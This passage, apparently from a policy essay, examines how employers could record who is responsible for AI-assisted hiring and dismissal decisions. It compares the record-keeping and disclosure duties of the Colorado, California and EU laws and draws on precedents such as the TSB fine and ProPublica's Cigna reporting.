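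Colorado's new law requires employers to keep whatever records are reasonably necessary to show that they complied, for at least three years after a decision. These may include the software's version, lists of changes and steps taken to reduce problems, but the statute doesn't mention the reviewer's name. An employer that has to designate a trained reviewer when someone asks for a review will probably need to record whom it designated, but the manager or recruiter who made the original decision may not be named in any record.

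Colorado law helps people identify the vendor. After an adverse decision, the employer must explain how to request the software's name and version and its developer's name, to the extent the developer has supplied that information. An applicant considering suing the vendor would otherwise have to guess which product the employer used, or find out by suing the employer.

### Responsibility maps

British financial regulators require banks to record responsibility more systematically. After the 2008 financial crisis and the scandal over rigged interest rates, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since 2016, each senior manager has needed a statement of their responsibilities. The bank must also keep a responsibilities map that shows how the statements fit together, so regulators can see in advance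 whether anyone is in charge of a given activity.

If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the senior manager responsible for that area, but only if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018 had locked many customers out of their accounts, and Abarca had not done enough to make sure that the bank's main supplier was ready for the move. The case is a useful precedent for bought-in hiring software because the regulator held an executive responsible for how carefully the bank supervised a supplier.

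Ordinary employers have no such duty, but they could draw a map for each hiring process. Zhao and Wei offer a useful vocabulary for it. They grade what a system may do as observing, recommending, preparing or executing, and allow the answer "not reported" for who makes the final decision. An honest map of Case A might look like this:

| Stage | What the software may do | Who decides | Person responsible |
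|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the product | Nothing | A person | Head of recruitment |
| Ranking 500 applicants | Recommend | The software orders the list | Head of recruitment |
| Stopping after 40 | Nothing | The recruiter, perhaps out of habit | Not recorded |
| Choosing 12 interviewees | Nothing | A person | Recruiter |
| Hiring three people | Nothing | A person | Hiring manager |

The third row is the most useful because no one is named in it as responsible for the decision that excluded 460 people. Before the next search, the company would have to make someone responsible for the cut-off.

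A map of responsibility that names only one person can be misleading. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system let crew members transfer steering from one station to another without realising it. A notice on the screen showed which station had control, but the text was so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong one was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and he later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Nobody who developed the system or decided to install it faced any known consequences. Everyone knew the captain was responsible for the ship, but that didn't help identify who was responsible for the screen.

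### A one-page record for Case B

Unlike a map, which covers a whole process, a decision record covers what happened to one person. The table shows one record of Case B as it happened and another as it might have gone if the manager had asked the worker about the low score. The times are invented.

| Entry | What happened | If the manager had asked |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the threshold | Operations manager, 90 items an hour | Operations manager, 90 items an hour |
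| Who decided | Line manager; personnel officer checked the paperwork | Line manager |
| What the reviewer saw | A report showing 80 items an hour and a flag | The same report, plus the count of 3,200 items and 40 hours |
| Time spent | 4 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Other evidence | None | The worker's account; the supervisor confirmed 8 hours of unloading |
| Result | Dismissal | No action; rate corrected to 100 |
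| Reason | Rate below 90 | 3,200 items in 32 hours of picking |
| Contact | None given | A personnel officer who can reopen the decision |

If a form had a field for "other evidence" and the entry were "none," the personnel officer should not approve the dismissal. No current form has that field, so the paperwork looks complete without the evidence.

The next table shows how much of this record each law would require the employer to write down or disclose. It assumes that the warehouse's software counts as AI, that the manager's quick reading falls short of California's standard for human involvement, and that all the laws have taken effect.

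| Entry | EU AI Act | California privacy rules | California SB 947 | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the threshold | No | Only if that person contributed to or approved the risk assessment | No | No |
| Who decided | No | Possibly the role, but not the name | That a person reviewed it, but not who | No |
| What the reviewer saw | Partly, in logs | An explanation of the output, on request | A description of the worker's data, on request | Types and sources of data, on request |
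| Time spent | No | No | No | No |
| Other evidence | No | Possibly, on request | No | No |
| Result | On request | On request | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Reason | Main elements, on request | How the employer used the output, on request | That the employer relied primarily on the software | The software's role, within 30 days |
| Contact | No | No named person | Yes | A process for requests, but no named person |

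None of the four laws requires anyone to state how long the reviewer spent on a decision, and only the California privacy rules might reveal who chose the threshold. SB 947 gives the worker a human contact, but the four laws together would not give the worker the reviewer's name.

The fuller record could also help the employer rebut Colorado's presumption of influence or defend itself in a case like the one Uber lost in Amsterdam. The cost is modest for dismissals. If a manager earning $50 an hour spends ten minutes on each record, 200 disciplinary cases a year would cost about $1,700.

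Rankings need a different arrangement, because writing a record for each of 500 applicants would take more than eight hours, even at one minute each. The company in Case A would do better to keep the map and an automatic list of which applications the recruiter opened. It could write individual reasons for the 28 applications that the recruiter read and turned down.

### What a log of approvals can prove

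Critics of record-keeping point out that a log shows only that someone using a certain account clicked "approve" at a certain time. The log would look the same whether a manager spent four minutes reading the report or four minutes thinking hard about it.

It is easier to show from logs that careful review didn't happen than that it did. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica obtained internal records from the American health insurer Cigna, whose doctors signed off on claims that software had marked for denial. Over two months the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process. Without the time records, outsiders would have had little evidence of how the claims were reviewed except the doctors' signatures.

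Written reasons are weaker evidence than they used to be, since a chatbot can write a reviewer a convincing paragraph in seconds. The employer should therefore ask for facts that someone else can check, rather than statements like "I carefully considered all relevant factors," which could appear on any form. For example, if a reviewer writes "The supervisor confirmed eight hours of unloading," one phone call would settle whether that is true.

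### Exposing junior staff

Naming the line manager on a dismissal can make it easier to turn that person into a moral crumple zone. Naming people can also lead to harassment, particularly when a recruiter's name goes to hundreds of disappointed applicants.

Employers can reduce both dangers by deciding separately whose names to record and whose to disclose. The employer would keep the full record in case a court or regulator needed it. The worker would get the name of a contact who can reopen the case, and the applicants in Case A would get the contact details of a staffed office. European law already makes a similar distinction. In *Pankki S* (2023), a man who was both a customer and an employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that people have no general right to the names of employees who acted on the employer's instructions.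 People can get the names only if they need them to exercise their rights effectively, and even then the court must take the employees' rights into account.

Anyone who thinks the affected person deserves to hear from whoever made the decision will find a contact a poor substitute. In a dismissal, the worker already knows the manager, so there is little reason to withhold the name, and the manager should attend the meeting. The case for withholding names is much stronger when a recruiter has rejected 497 strangers.

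The record should also include senior people. If it lists the manager but not whoever chose the threshold, an investigator will start with the manager and may well stop there.

### Watching the reviewers

A log of how long managers spend on each decision is a kind of performance report. An employer could use it to rank recruiters by minutes per application, and the recruiters would then face the same problems as the worker in Case B. If they learn that anything under three minutes looks bad, some will leave applications open without reading them, and the employer will have worse evidence than before it set the target.

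The best protection is to limit how the records are used. An employer could promise to use review times only to investigate complaints and to check whether workloads allow enough time, not to appraise individuals. In Germany, a works council could insist on such a promise. If the employer used AI to evaluate its reviewers from the logs, that system would also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

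It is still hard to know whether reviewers do their job without some monitoring. The employer could reduce it by recording how long recruiters take on only a random tenth of decisions. That would be enough to show whether they generally rush, but it would usually miss the particular decision that someone later complains about.

### Paperwork in place of scrutiny

A company can file the required paperwork and reveal very little, as some of New York City's bias audits showed. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that every company in a supply chain may believe it complies while the combined system discriminates. In Case A, 460 perfect records could each show that an applicant had a low score, but none would show that the parser had left women's experience blank.

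Forms also grow longer over time, because people add a question after each new problem. After years of complaints from financial firms, the British government proposed in July 2025 to halve the administrative burden of its regime for senior managers. A one-page limit would help an employer keep the form short, because adding a question would mean removing another.

Having someone read the records is the more important safeguard. Suppose one in ten of a year's 200 disciplinary decisions rested on the software's report alone. A personnel department that picked 20 of the 200 records at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of those decisions. Reading the 20 records and phoning a supervisor about each would take perhaps two days a year. The person who does this needs the authority to reopen a dismissal and should not report to the managers whose decisions are in the sample.
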